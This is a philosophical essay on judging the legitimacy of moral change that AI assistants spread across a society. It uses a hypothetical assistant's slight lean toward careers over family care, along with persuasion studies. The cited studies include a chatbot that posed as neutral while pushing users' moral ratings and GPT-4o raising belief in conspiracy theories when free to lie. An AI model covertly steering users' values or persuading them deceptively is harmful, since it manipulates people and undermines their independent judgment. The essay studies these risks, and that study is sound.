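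In the care example, the first condition concerns whether other views about family duty can still reach the people who are deciding. They probably can at first, but less easily once friends and relatives start repeating the assistant's answers. Much depends on how one defines the market. The Court treated beer sold in pubs and beer sold in shops as separate markets, and here one would have to decide whether a sermon about honouring one's parents competes with advice someone reads the night before she accepts a job.

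If other views have been shut out, the second condition determines what to examine next. The woman's conversation contributes next to nothing, but under the Court's method one would count all ten million of the company's conversations together, which amounts to judging its policy. The European Commission's 2014 notice on minor agreements gives rough thresholds for markets in goods and services. It treats this kind of closure as unlikely if similar agreements cover less than 30% of the market, and generally regards a supplier with a market share of 5% or less as too small to contribute significantly. A company that advised most of the people facing this decision would be far above the 5% threshold, and a start-up that advised 1% of them would be below it.

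The comparison has weaknesses. Delimitis had promised to buy his beer from Henninger, whereas the woman has promised nothing and can ask whomever she likes. A court can also void a contract and leave the publican free to buy elsewhere, but it cannot undo a belief or give back the years that someone spent away from her father. And if fifty companies each had 2% of a closed market, they might all escape responsibility under the Court's second condition. Anyone who still thought the companies should act would have to rely on Young's kind of responsibility.

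The most serious weakness is that the Court wanted to keep the market open to competing sellers. Five companies' assistants might compete fiercely, and users might switch between them every week, so new companies could easily find customers. That market would be open even though all five assistants gave careers the same extra sentence.

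## Standards for judging how a whole society's moral views change

Judging whether a society's views changed in an acceptable way requires a standard for the whole process, because an open market for assistants isn't enough to show that they did. Philosophers have proposed several standards that might work, although mostly for other subjects, such as moral progress, the authority of the state or one person's development.

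### Reasons and the experience of those affected

John Newton was a devout Christian who traded in slaves without scruple. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens a lecture on moral progress with his story. Slavery is a useful case because hardly anyone now doubts that it was wrong, so people can ask how that view won.

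Anderson doesn't think the antislavery movement won mainly by debate. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she points out that slaveholders had arguments too, and filled volumes with the claim that slaves were happier than northern workers, whom an employer could throw out in a recession. The best evidence against them was that slaves kept escaping to the north, while free workers did not go south asking to be enslaved. Anderson holds that moral principles are those everybody could agree to live by. When people run away, break tools or walk off a plantation without a pass, they show that they don't accept the rules, which she takes as evidence that the rules are wrong.

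Anderson also thinks that clever people reasoning alone are unlikely to notice their own bias. The French philosopher Condorcet believed that slavery violated people's rights, yet he proposed a scheme that would have kept most people born into it enslaved for decades, to protect the economy and the owners' fortunes. By contrast, he wanted women to be granted their rights at once. Anderson compares resistance from below to the blinding in a drug trial, because both counteract a bias that careful thought doesn't remove. Both justify more confidence in the conclusion, though they don't make it certain.

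The resistance continued after abolition. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) describes how freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States fought over what free labour would mean. She concludes that their participation led to freer working conditions in all three places than many white abolitionists' abstract arguments would have produced.

To apply this standard, an assessor needs to know how people fared under the old morality and the new one, whether they could make that known, and whether it affected what everyone else came to believe. The care example does badly, because an extra sentence about promotion prospects conveys nobody's experience of leaving a parent or of being left, and the parents took no part in the conversations. The example of the women who stopped nursing their husbands' parents does much better, because they had done the work and knew how hard it was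 on them. In the care example, the new view could gain support later if old people reported after ten years that they were content with paid carers and a weekly call.

It is hard to decide whose resistance counts. Counting the people who resist isn't enough, because white southerners also organised in large numbers to keep segregation. Anderson can discount that as the powerful defending their position, and in the American South it was obvious who the powerful were. It is much less obvious who holds power when a daughter would lose her job if she stayed to care for her father, and he can't wash himself if she leaves. Some of those affected can't resist at all. People with advanced dementia can't organise a boycott, and neither can animals, yet many countries have passed laws to protect animals. A standard based on experience therefore has to let some people speak for others, and someone has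 to check that they do so faithfully.

Philip Kitcher puts more faith in conversation. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists the eleven principles of Kitcher's method, which he calls democratic contractualism. Inquiry starts when some person or group resents something that the accepted morality permits, and the complaint is urgent. It then consists of an "ideal conversation", which has three requirements:

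- It represents the perspective of everyone with a stake in the matter.
- Every proposal, and every judgement in its support, has to fit the best available information.
- The participants engage with one another's needs and feelings.

A change counts as progress if it would survive an endless series of such conversations. Kitcher wants real people to use the method, and in Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he calls France's Citizens' Convention on Climate a good start.

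Kitcher's test for progress is an awkward test of legitimacy because it depends on what people *would* endorse. Suppose carers, parents and employers would all endorse the new view of family duty after a conversation of the right kind. The society might still have reached that view through a bias nobody noticed, in which case it would have made progress by luck. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) explores a bolder reading, on which a change is progressive because it followed the right procedure, much as the result of a fair lottery is fair whoever wins. Legitimacy and progress would then largely coincide. The paper concludes that whether any such theory can work is still an open question.

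It also examines a case that is hard for Kitcher, in which the people a morality restricts accept the restriction. If women believe that public life isn't for them, they don't complain, and sympathetic men may infer that nothing is wrong. Kitcher calls this false consciousness. He proposes that societies review such restrictions periodically, even when nobody has objected. The care example would need a similar review, since the woman who took the job is content.

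Moral change in history also looks less like a conversation than it does in Kitcher's method. Kellogg quotes a documentary about women's suffrage: "They didn't give us the vote. We took it." He thinks neither talk nor the seizure of power explains how people's settled preferences change, and that conflict itself can change them. For instance, Jack Kevorkian's conviction for helping a patient die opened a debate that had been stuck on whether such deaths were suicide or homicide.

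Accident also plays a part in moral change. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown attributes the start of the British campaign against the slave trade in the late 1780s largely to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Reasons could still have driven the change even if a war decided its timing. To test this, one can ask what would have happened without the reasons. If slavery had been as pleasant as its defenders claimed, the same war would hardly have produced an abolition movement. In the care example, by contrast, deleting the extra sentence would make the change disappear even if the facts about jobs and fathers stayed the same.

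### Who had the influence

A second standard is based on how influence was distributed rather than on the reasons. Political philosophers often object to large campaign donations because they think citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence their government, and one could demand the same for influence over a society's morals. Equal opportunity doesn't require equal influence. If one carer writes a memoir that a million people read and another watches television, the second has no complaint, provided she had a similar chance to write a memoir and find readers.

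An assessor would need to know who listens to whom, and how much, like the weights in the DeGroot model. They would also need to know how the most influential people gained their position and whether others could have done the same. The care example fairly clearly fails on this second point, because no association of carers could raise the money to train a rival model, and most carers couldn't get their experience into the existing one if they tried.

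Influence over a society's moral views can be unequal for good reasons. A nurse who has watched two hundred families cope with dementia deserves more of a hearing than a student who has watched none. An equal share can also be too little for the people with the most at stake. In 1860, about one in eight people in the United States was enslaved. With equal influence for everyone, enslaved people would have had only about an eighth of the say over whether other people could own them.

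Philip Pettit's theory of freedom leads to a stricter version of the standard. Pettit holds that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) summarises this tradition as holding that arbitrary power over people is enough for domination, even if nobody uses it. An assessor applying this version needs to know what the company could do to the assistant's answers and what would stop it, but hardly needs to read the answers themselves.

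At present there may be little to stop the company from using the assistant to manipulate people, which is close to Benn and Lazar's objection to concentrated power. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, but not honestly offering reasons, so the worry is about what the company could do rather than how the assistant behaves now. The fault would exist from the day of release, before anyone's views had changed, and correcting the assistant's lean would not remove it. The company would have less of this power if it had to publish every change to its instructions and its users could leave easily.

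But even if a power is objectionable, a change of view that happens under it may not be. Imagine a colony whose governor may close any newspaper but never does. Over twenty years, the colonists persuade one another to give up duelling. On Pettit's account, the governor dominated them the whole time, but it would be strange to conclude that they had given up duelling in an unacceptable way. Domination is a good reason to worry about future changes in a society's views, but a weaker reason to condemn past ones.

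### Power that produces its own acceptance

The governor would be more worrying if schoolbooks he commissioned had convinced the colonists that colonies need governors. Bernard Williams had this kind of case in mind when he argued, in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), that a state has to justify its power to each person over whom it claims authority, and that its ability to coerce people can't be the justification. Otherwise ruling people would be no different from being at war with them, as the Spartans openly were with the Helots, whom they kept as slaves.

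A ruler could get round this by training people to accept whatever justification he offers. Williams therefore adds what he calls the critical theory principle: if the coercive power that needs justifying produced people's acceptance, that acceptance doesn't count.

Aytac reconstructs how the test works from an earlier book by Williams, *Truth and Truthfulness*. One imagines the disadvantaged people asking a series of questions about their own beliefs. Suppose a farm girl believes that the local nobles deserve to rule:

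1. She asks why she believes it, and the answer is that her teachers told her.
2. She asks why she trusts the teachers, and finds that she does so because the nobles vouch for them.
3. She asks whether the teachers would have said the same if it were false. They would, since the nobles pay them.
4. She looks for some other way to check, and there isn't one.

Her belief has turned out to rest only on the nobles' power, and Williams thinks that someone who discovers this no longer has a reason to hold the belief. It could still be true, but the nobles no longer have the right to cite her agreement.

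Read strictly, the principle doesn't apply to the care example, because the assistant coerces nobody and a belief that careers come first doesn't justify the company's power. It would apply to some similar cases. For example, an employer who can dismiss staff might give them an in-house assistant that treats moving for work as normal. If the staff then accepted compulsory transfers because of what the assistant told them, the employer couldn't use their acceptance as a defence. A similar problem, without the coercion, would arise if people thought it wise to bring their moral problems to an assistant mainly because assistants had told them so.

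The questions themselves are useful in other cases too. If the woman in the care example learned about the lean, she could ask whether the assistant would have given careers the extra sentence even if it wasn't warranted. If the lean was an accident of the training text, the assistant probably would have. That gives her a reason to reconsider her view but doesn't oblige her to give it up, because unlike the farm girl she has other evidence, including thirty-odd years of knowing her father.

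Williams thought the principle sound but said it is difficult to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power. A woman might come to believe that her country's courts are fair at a school the state forced her to attend, and the same school might teach her to read the newspapers that expose corrupt judges. If any contribution from the state cancels her acceptance, hardly anyone's acceptance of a modern state counts. But if acceptance is cancelled only when the state is its sole cause, a ruler can escape the principle by leaving people one small independent reason to like him.

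Aytac raises a different objection, which is that some people may support a government because its harshness toward a group they dislike makes them feel better about their own group. The government's power has produced their support, so under the principle that support doesn't count, yet nobody has coerced the supporters themselves. Aytac concludes that the principle detects a fault in how people form beliefs, which isn't the same as domination. This is a problem for Williams, whose theory of the state depends on telling rule from domination. It is less of a problem for a standard for judging moral change, since an assessor would want to find such faults.

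### Control over the change

Nora Ammann's account starts with the individual. In her view, a change in a person's values is more legitimate the more that person determined it and could slow, stop or redirect it along the way. By this measure, the elder brother's change of mind about family duty rates well and the younger's badly. In one of Ammann's own examples, Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he keeps going to concerts until he loves it. In another, Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system shows Finley one jazz video after another, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

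Ammann finds Daniel's change largely unproblematic, but Finley's neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The woman in the care example is most like Finley, because she chose to ask but couldn't avoid an emphasis she didn't know about.

*The Value Change Problem (sequence)* states its central claim about value change in both "humans and society", but its examples Daniel and Finley are individuals, and it isn't obvious what self-determination means for sixty million people. Saying that a society determines its own change when each member does would mean judging conversations one at a time again, which misses any lean they share.

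The alternative is to treat the society as the self. It would control a change if its members could notice it happening, argue about it and alter course together. Noticing a slow change is difficult. Suppose the lean lowers the average weight on family duty by half a point every year without fading, and a national survey samples 1,000 new people each time. With the spread of 20 points used earlier, comparing two surveys can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 2.5 points, which takes five years to build up. By then, the accumulated shift would be changing about 500,000 of the ten million decisions made each year, and the surveys wouldn't show what caused it.

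Changing course is also different for a society than for one person. A woman may be unable to undo her decision because her father has died, while her society can still change its mind about the next generation of fathers. A society may also be unable to go back even when each person is willing to return home, because the day centre has shut and the siblings who would have shared the work live in four different cities.

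The hardest part of the analogy is that societies change partly by replacing their members. Daniel remembers being bored by jazz, but the grandchildren in the care example never held the old view of family duty, so they haven't changed their minds about it and have nothing to correct. Smyth (2020), in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, thinks this is the normal condition. He writes that it "strains credulity" that any of us rejects slavery mainly because we each thought it over and found rejecting it reasonable. People inherit most of their morality from processes that began before they were born. If so, control over the original change can't make an inherited view acceptable. It may matter more whether the grandchildren can still find out what the old view was and why people held it.

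Changes that are easy to undo are not always better. The Thirteenth Amendment put the abolition of slavery into the American constitution so that a later majority would struggle to reverse it, and few people think this made abolition less legitimate. Similarly, a gambler who has himself banned from every casino in the country gives up some control over his future to gain more control overall.

Other proposed conditions overlap with these standards. One is public deliberation, in which people argue openly about a change before it becomes custom. Another is a variety of sources that don't copy one another, so that a mistake in one doesn't spread to everyone. A third is that the society should still be able to reverse the change if it turns out badly, though the Thirteenth Amendment suggests a reservation about this condition.

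### What to compare the influence with

One reply to this is that societies have never formed their moral views free of influence, so an assistant could not have diverted them from an untouched state. Technology alone has been changing morals for centuries. Danaher and Sætra (2022), in *Technology and moral change*, give the example of cheap, effective contraception, which made sex outside marriage less risky and, according to some scholars, weakened the taboo against it. They also discuss the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's work on obstetric ultrasound. By showing the foetus as separate from its mother, the scan encourages people to think of the foetus as an independent being with rights, even though the scan contains no opinion or recommendation about abortion.

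An assistant that kept quiet about family duty would also have effects. Suppose it refused every question about whether to move. People with a wise sister would ask her, but others would decide alone, perhaps with the job offer in front of them and their father three hundred miles away. If the assistant still helped with removal firms and rental contracts, people might come to see moving as a logistical problem.

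The size of an assistant's influence therefore depends on the comparison. Suppose that after ten years of the lean the average weight on family duty is 45. It might have been 50 with a balanced assistant, 53 with one that refused such questions, and 56 with no assistants at all. The influence is then 5, 8 or 11 points. These figures don't conflict, because each uses a different baseline. A company deciding whether to correct the lean should compare it with the balanced assistant it could have released. A society deciding whether to allow such products at all should use the comparison with no assistants. Neither should treat the society's old view as neutral, since that view also had causes, some of which may have been worse influences than a chatbot.

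Smyth offers a broader answer, borrowed from the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn had described scientists' adoption of a new theory as something like a sudden switch in perception that happens to them, rather than a decision they make. Sceptics concluded that scientific knowledge was relative to a social framework. Smyth thinks they were assuming, without saying so, that only a mind free of social causes could know anything. Without that assumption, we can ask which social processes are better at finding the truth, and a network of researchers who partly trust and partly doubt one another seems to do rather well. He wants moral philosophers to examine the history of moral beliefs in the same way.

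This seems right, so the baseline problem doesn't defeat the four standards. None of them requires people to be free of influence. They separate better influence from worse by how sensitive it is to experience, how it is distributed, how circular it is, or how much control it leaves people. The comparison with science makes moral views look somewhat easier to test than they are. Doctors who act on a false theory of disease eventually lose patients, and other doctors can count the deaths, but a society with a bad view of old age may go on thinking that it is doing fine. Anderson would reply that people can test moral principles by living under them, but in this case the test works only if somebody asks old people how their lives are going.

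### Who may apply the standards

Someone has to judge whether a society's moral change is legitimate, and they need enough authority for their judgment to matter. The history of abolition shows why this is dangerous. Defenders of slavery insisted that the slaves were content, which made it easy to treat abolitionists as agitators who were corrupting public opinion. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives set antislavery petitions aside without debating them. An official body with the power to stop illegitimate moral change would probably have objected to much about the abolitionists, who were a small, well-organised minority with their own printing presses.

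A ministry that corrected every lean it disliked would have more influence than any company and would fail most of the standards it was enforcing. After ten years most citizens might approve of its corrections, but by Williams's reasoning their approval would count for little if the corrections had produced it. The company is no better suited to the job, since it would be judging its own product. Anderson doubts that philosophers could do the job alone, because they are few, unrepresentative of humanity and badly placed to know what other people can accept. Kellogg says that Kitcher's scheme gives them the more modest role of making sure somebody regularly questions the status quo.

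A panel of ordinary citizens, chosen by lot and dissolved after it reports, would hold less power than any of these. It would still face a problem that Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, finds in Kitcher's ideal conversation. That conversation is supposed to include everyone, but also to consist of people with certain virtues. A panel open to all will include a few people who think old people are a nuisance, and anyone who screens them out would have a large say in the verdict.

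It helps to limit the panel of judges to measuring and publishing, so that it doesn't have to declare a change legitimate or illegitimate. Williams regarded the considerations behind a state's legitimacy as matters of degree, and the yes-or-no verdict as artificial and needed only for certain purposes. The panel could report that an assistant gives careers 8% more space than family, that the change in public opinion began before the assistant was released, and that nobody has interviewed the parents. Companies, voters and the parents could then argue about what to do.

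The panel also influences society by publishing, mostly through its choice of what to investigate. If it investigated only leans toward careers and none toward family, its reports could all be accurate and still push society in one direction. The panel could let the public choose by examining any lean that enough people petition against. But petitions take time to organise, so people with little to spare, such as those nursing a parent, would have less say in what gets examined.

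## What to say when the conversation and the process get different verdicts

A panel investigating the care example might report that every conversation was honest but that the public changed its mind for a poor reason. Those are separate verdicts, one on the conversations and one on the process. Each can be favourable or unfavourable, so there are four combinations.

In the easiest case, both the conversation and the process are acceptable. Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) describes a dispute over whether correcting people's false beliefs makes them hold those beliefs more firmly. Two researchers had found that it did, and two others had found that it didn't. The four then designed a larger study together, and all of them checked the results, which showed that corrections generally don't backfire. If researchers who disagreed about family duty worked together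 in the same way to study old people whose children had moved away, and the public changed its view after arguing over the findings, there would be little to object to in either the conversations or the process.

Acceptable conversations can also belong to an unacceptable process. Slate Star Codex mentions the journalist Tim Harford's example of tobacco companies that paid for accurate research into causes of disease other than smoking. A scientist who showed that asbestos causes cancer was right, and a reporter who wrote about it told her readers something true and useful. But the companies were paying to draw attention away from cigarettes, and enough such accurate reports could leave the public badly misinformed about smoking.

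In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the chatbot posed as neutral while pushing people's moral ratings. If a government gave every assistant in the country instructions like those and then closed any newspaper that objected, both the individual conversations and the wider social process would be illegitimate.

The remaining combination, unacceptable speech in an acceptable process, is the hardest to believe in. The political theorist John Dryzek gives the example of Pauline Hanson, an Australian populist who often used racial stereotypes. He thinks her campaigns nevertheless made Australian politics more open to argument in one respect. They gave a definite shape to views that people had taken for granted or pushed to the margins, so that others could have engaged with those views in public.

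### One-sided speech that improves a debate

Dryzek's judgement comes from deliberative democracy, a school of thought which holds that political decisions are legitimate when free and equal citizens have justified them to one another. Researchers first applied this idea to single forums, such as a parliament or a citizens' panel. *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy* (2012), by Fung, Mansbridge, Thompson and five other theorists, argues that no single forum could do enough to legitimate most of a democracy's decisions. It proposes judging the whole system of parliaments, courts, newspapers, campaigns and everyday talk.

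A part of the system can then be poor by itself and still useful. Highly partisan rhetoric may break the rule that people should listen to their opponents, but it may also bring in citizens whom politer speakers ignored. Robert Goodin goes further and spreads the virtues of good discussion across a sequence of party meetings, parliamentary debates, election campaigns and bargaining, so no stage needs all of them.

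Fung and colleagues warn that without criteria for when bad behaviour helps the system, a theorist can describe almost anything as contributing to it. They therefore say that one should judge the system as a whole "in addition to" judging its parts.

Owen and Smith, in *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn*, think this still leaves the most important question open, because the essay barely explains how to weigh a bad part against a good whole. Hanson's rhetoric often targeted vulnerable groups and undermined their standing as equal citizens. Excusing it because it opened up the debate treats those people as a means to other people's better discussion. Mutual respect could even increase across a country as a whole while one minority received less of it. Owen and Smith compare this to Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons by letting gains to some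 people make up for losses to others.

They also argue that showing an offensive speech started a useful debate isn't enough to defend it, because a more respectful speech might have started the same one. Defenders of disruptive speech tend to skip this comparison. One remedy they consider is to require every part of the system to meet a "deliberative minimum" of respect. Following Archon Fung, they make an exception for people who are oppressed or shut out of politics, who may depart further from the usual rules the worse their circumstances are.

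In the care example, a church could offer an assistant that openly argues for staying with one's parents. If every other assistant leaned toward careers, the church's assistant would add a neglected view, and its users would know to look elsewhere for the opposite one. The slight lean can't be defended in this way. People who don't know an answer is one-sided have no reason to look for the other side, and if all the popular assistants share the lean, none of them presents that other side.

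### Three ways to relate the two verdicts

On one view, a process is legitimate if every act in it is, as Nozick held about property. A man might read widely, talk to his father for a month and decide to take the distant job. His neighbours may have reached the same view carelessly, but that doesn't make his change of mind any worse. Someone who calls the society's change illegitimate seems to count his careful decision as part of something improper. And if everybody can defend their decision as he can, it is hard to see whose change of mind the criticism is about.

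A defender can answer the tobacco counterexample by saying that deciding what to fund was itself a dishonest act. A hypothetical case without the companies avoids this reply. For thirty years, researchers study asbestos and neglect smoking, because asbestos workers are easy to find and their employers keep good records. Every study is accurate, and every editor prints the best of what arrives. The public comes to think of cancer as a disease of factories and sees nothing wrong with smoking around children. Nobody did anything unacceptable, so the position implies that this moral view came about in an acceptable way, even though it depended on which records were easy to get.

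The position also can't be used to judge most real moral changes, because they take decades and somebody always lies along the way. One invented statistic among ten million honest conversations surely shouldn't determine whether the change was legitimate. But to explain why not, a defender has to ask how much the lie contributed to the result, which is already a question about the process.

A second position is that acts matter only through what they contribute to the process. Criminal trials are its best support. A defence barrister mentions only what helps her client. That would be poor conduct in a friend advising someone whether to forgive a burglar, but it is useful in court because a prosecutor answers her and the jury hears both. If no prosecutor answered her, the same speech would mislead the jury, so nobody could judge it from the transcript alone.

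The position goes wrong when an act helps the process but harms a particular person. Suppose newspapers have ignored an association of carers for years. The association invents a story about an old man who died alone after his children moved away, and every newspaper prints it. A reporter exposes the invention within a week, but by then hundreds of real families have written in, and the country is having its first informed argument about old age. Before the exposure, one reader turned down a job because of the story. He has a complaint against the association, because it lied to him about something that mattered to him and he acted on the lie. The position can't account for his complaint, because it judges acts only by their effect on the process, and the process improved.

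The third position applies both standards, each to a different complaint. The reader who turned down the job can demand an apology from the association, and perhaps compensation, even if the national debate has improved. The woman in the care example has no such grievance against anyone, but she and her neighbours can together ask somebody to look for leans and publish the results, even if each answer was honest. A theory with only one standard would have to dismiss one of these complaints, and both seem reasonable.

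This position has its own hard case in the carers' association, the night before it publishes. Judged by both standards, the false story would wrong its readers and improve the debate, which leaves open whether the association should publish it. Fung's exception counts in favour, since the newspapers had shut the carers out. The comparison that Owen and Smith ask for counts against, because the association could have tried picketing the newspapers or finding a true story as striking as the false one. Those alternatives probably settle this case against publishing, but the question would remain open if the carers had already tried everything else.

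It is awkward to give two answers to what sounds like one question. Someone who asks whether the country's change of view was legitimate is asking about the change, so the verdict on the process comes closer to answering her question. She can learn from the verdict on the conversations whether anyone was wronged along the way. That verdict also affects the one on the process, because a process that relied heavily on lies would not have changed people's minds by giving them reasons.

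### One sound argument, told to millions

Judging the process also has a drawback, because it can seem to condemn people for being convinced. Suppose the assistant gives ten million people a sound argument that sons owe their parents as much care as daughters do. The argument is that if your brother told you that looking after your father was your job because you are a woman, you would ask what being a woman had to do with it, and he would have no good answer. Assume that the assistant leaves out nothing important and that everyone who reads the argument is convinced.

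It would be odd to call this change illegitimate, though it shares much of what seemed troubling about the care example. One company's product moved a whole society in one direction within a year, no rival source had comparable reach, and nobody asked the parents. But when mathematicians all accept a theorem after reading the same proof, nobody thinks they should have waited for a second proof from a different publisher.

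The two cases differ partly in what explains the shift. The woman who took the job had reasons, such as the salary and the chance of promotion, and they may have been good ones. But a balanced answer would have given her the same reasons. They explain her decision but not the half-point fall in the society's average, which came from an extra sentence that told people almost nothing new. In the brother's case, people would have lacked the reason that changed their minds if they had never met the argument, so that reason explains both each decision and the shift.

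A researcher could test this, at least roughly, by giving a second group a faulty version of the argument, in which the brother works on an oil rig for nine months of the year and so has an ordinary excuse for doing less. If just as many people in that group concluded that he owed his father as many hours of care as his sister did, they were probably responding to the assistant's fluency or authority rather than to the argument.

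Truthfulness alone would not pass this test. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was free to lie, it raised belief about as much as it lowered it, by 11.9 and 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

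Requiring the model to be accurate gave the truth an advantage of more than two to one, but the model still persuaded people of things that were mostly false. About 6% of its claims in favour of the theories remained inaccurate. A speaker can also mislead by choosing which accurate claims to make, as the tobacco companies did.

### Whether the opposite argument would have spread

The argument about the brother may explain why each person changed her mind, but the developer's policy explains why ten million people heard that argument and not another. So one might ask whether an equally sound argument on the other side would have spread as easily.

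Taken literally, the question makes no sense. A sound argument has true premises that guarantee its conclusion, so two sound arguments can't reach contradictory conclusions. If the argument about the brother is sound, there is no sound argument for the opposite view that anyone could have missed. The question has to take one of two other forms. If an argument is meant to settle the matter, we can ask whether a good objection would have reached the same people, had there been one. When there are true considerations on both sides, as there are about the job and the father, we can ask whether each side got a fair chance to persuade. Emphasis can influence people most in this second kind of case, because no argument settles how much weight each consideration deserves.

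Slate Star Codex calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right. Violence works equally well for both sides, and the essay suggests that moving documentaries do too. Debate has this advantage in ideal conditions, where people are charitable and intelligent and can hear the better case. A single assistant that chooses the arguments for everybody could remove that advantage without lying.

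The evidence suggests that present models don't argue equally well for both sides. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism on a scale from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their opinions. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model held that position, but only 0.38 toward "too far" when it held the other. The researchers hadn't told the model to persuade anyone. When they gave it no position, people still moved 0.37 points toward "not far enough".

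That last result resembles the care example, but the shift is larger, at 3.7 points on a 100-point scale, or about seven times the invented lean. However, it was measured on only one topic and right after the conversation. The control group made recordings, which makes it less likely that people changed their views merely because they had put their thoughts into words.

The model also did not argue equally well for the two positions. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it addressed the reasons given by 83% of the people who disagreed with it. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it did so for only 24%, and it changed the subject much more often. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model argued worse for a position that went against its tendencies. They also acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for "too far", in which case even a perfectly fair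 process would be lopsided.

One could separate these explanations by asking thoughtful people who hold each position to write the best case for it, and then having the model present both. If the gap in persuasion closed, the model had been causing it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives some reason to expect this result. In debates on subjective questions, models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured, yet their arguments against their own leanings tended to win direct comparisons of quality.

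Listeners may not make up for a model's weaknesses. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people questions about science, logic and probability, and then had a language model argue for a particular answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned which models to trust. They followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right, and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Participants who never saw the answers followed the always-wrong model 48% of the time, at least as often as the reliable one. True answers had an advantage over false ones only when people were already very confident.

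Nobody can show people the correct answer about family duty after each conversation, so the group that wasn't shown answers is the closer comparison. An assistant with a bad moral argument might be about as persuasive as one with a good argument, and users might not learn from experience to tell them apart.

People who accepted the argument about the brother have a good reason for their view, and it seems right to call their change of mind legitimate. But if the assistant could just as easily have convinced them that daughters are naturally patient and should therefore do the nursing, the society was lucky to get the argument it did. The fault would lie in an arrangement that leaves so much to luck. That would give people a reason to demand more critics and more sources before the next argument arrives, but they wouldn't have to give up what they learned from this one.

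### What someone who holds the view should do

A man who grew up after an illegitimate change in opinion, and who holds the new view, would be wrong to conclude that the view must be false because of how it spread. Dismissing a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was not evidence for the structure, but chemists later found strong evidence for it.

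The origin of a belief can still matter. Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, surveys arguments that begin with what does or doesn't explain why people have certain beliefs and end with a negative assessment of those beliefs. Philosophers have aimed them at morality, religion and even belief in ordinary objects. The farm girl's questions about the nobles followed a common version, which has four steps:

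1. Some influence explains why a person holds a belief.
2. The influence would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The person has no other good support for it.
4. So, once she learns all this, she should stop relying on the belief.

The argument avoids the genetic fallacy because it concludes that the belief needs an independent check, not that it is false. Similarly, a woman who discovers that her thermometer has been stuck at 20 degrees for a month should find another thermometer rather than infer that the room is at some other temperature.

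The argument fails at the first step for most people in the care example, because only one in fifty of those who took the job did so because of the lean. Nobody who took it can tell whether she is one of them, so a sensible response would be a small correction, such as giving family duty half a point more weight than feels right. That changes the answer only for someone who was almost undecided. After years of accumulated influence, the correction would have to be larger and would be harder to estimate.

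The third step often fails too, because people can come to hold a belief for good reasons even if it first spread by bad means. If a ministry used fake accounts and invented statistics to convince a country that sons owe their parents as much care as daughters do, a young man who learned of this could still find the argument about the brother sound. The country's change of view would remain illegitimate, because the ministry deceived his parents' generation and his good reason doesn't change how the view spread.

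Such checking is less reliable when the influence has affected how a person checks. If years of emphasis have made promotion seem exciting to him and nursing seem dreary, those impressions will shape how he weighs his reasons, and he will probably decide that he was right all along. Moral questions have no independent measure he can check his judgment against, and the nearest substitutes are facts that the influence didn't supply, people who formed their views in another country or an earlier decade, and what his father says about living alone.

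If the older view took hold because daughters had no say, the same four steps cast at least as much doubt on it. Someone who learns that both views spread in bad ways has to compare the reasons for each and be less confident in whichever one feels natural to him.

People can recover well from deception when someone tells them exactly what was false. In one of the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model talked participants into a conspiracy theory. They then learned that it had misled them and had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A lean is harder to correct because the assistant made no false claim to rebut. People would need to hear what a fuller answer would have included about their fathers, and then reconsider the decision.

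The same applies to laws. Suppose a parliament cut carers' leave because of a view that turned out to have spread illegitimately. That would be a good reason to debate the cut again, this time with carers and their parents taking part, but not to restore the old law without a debate, because the view behind the old law may have spread no more legitimately.
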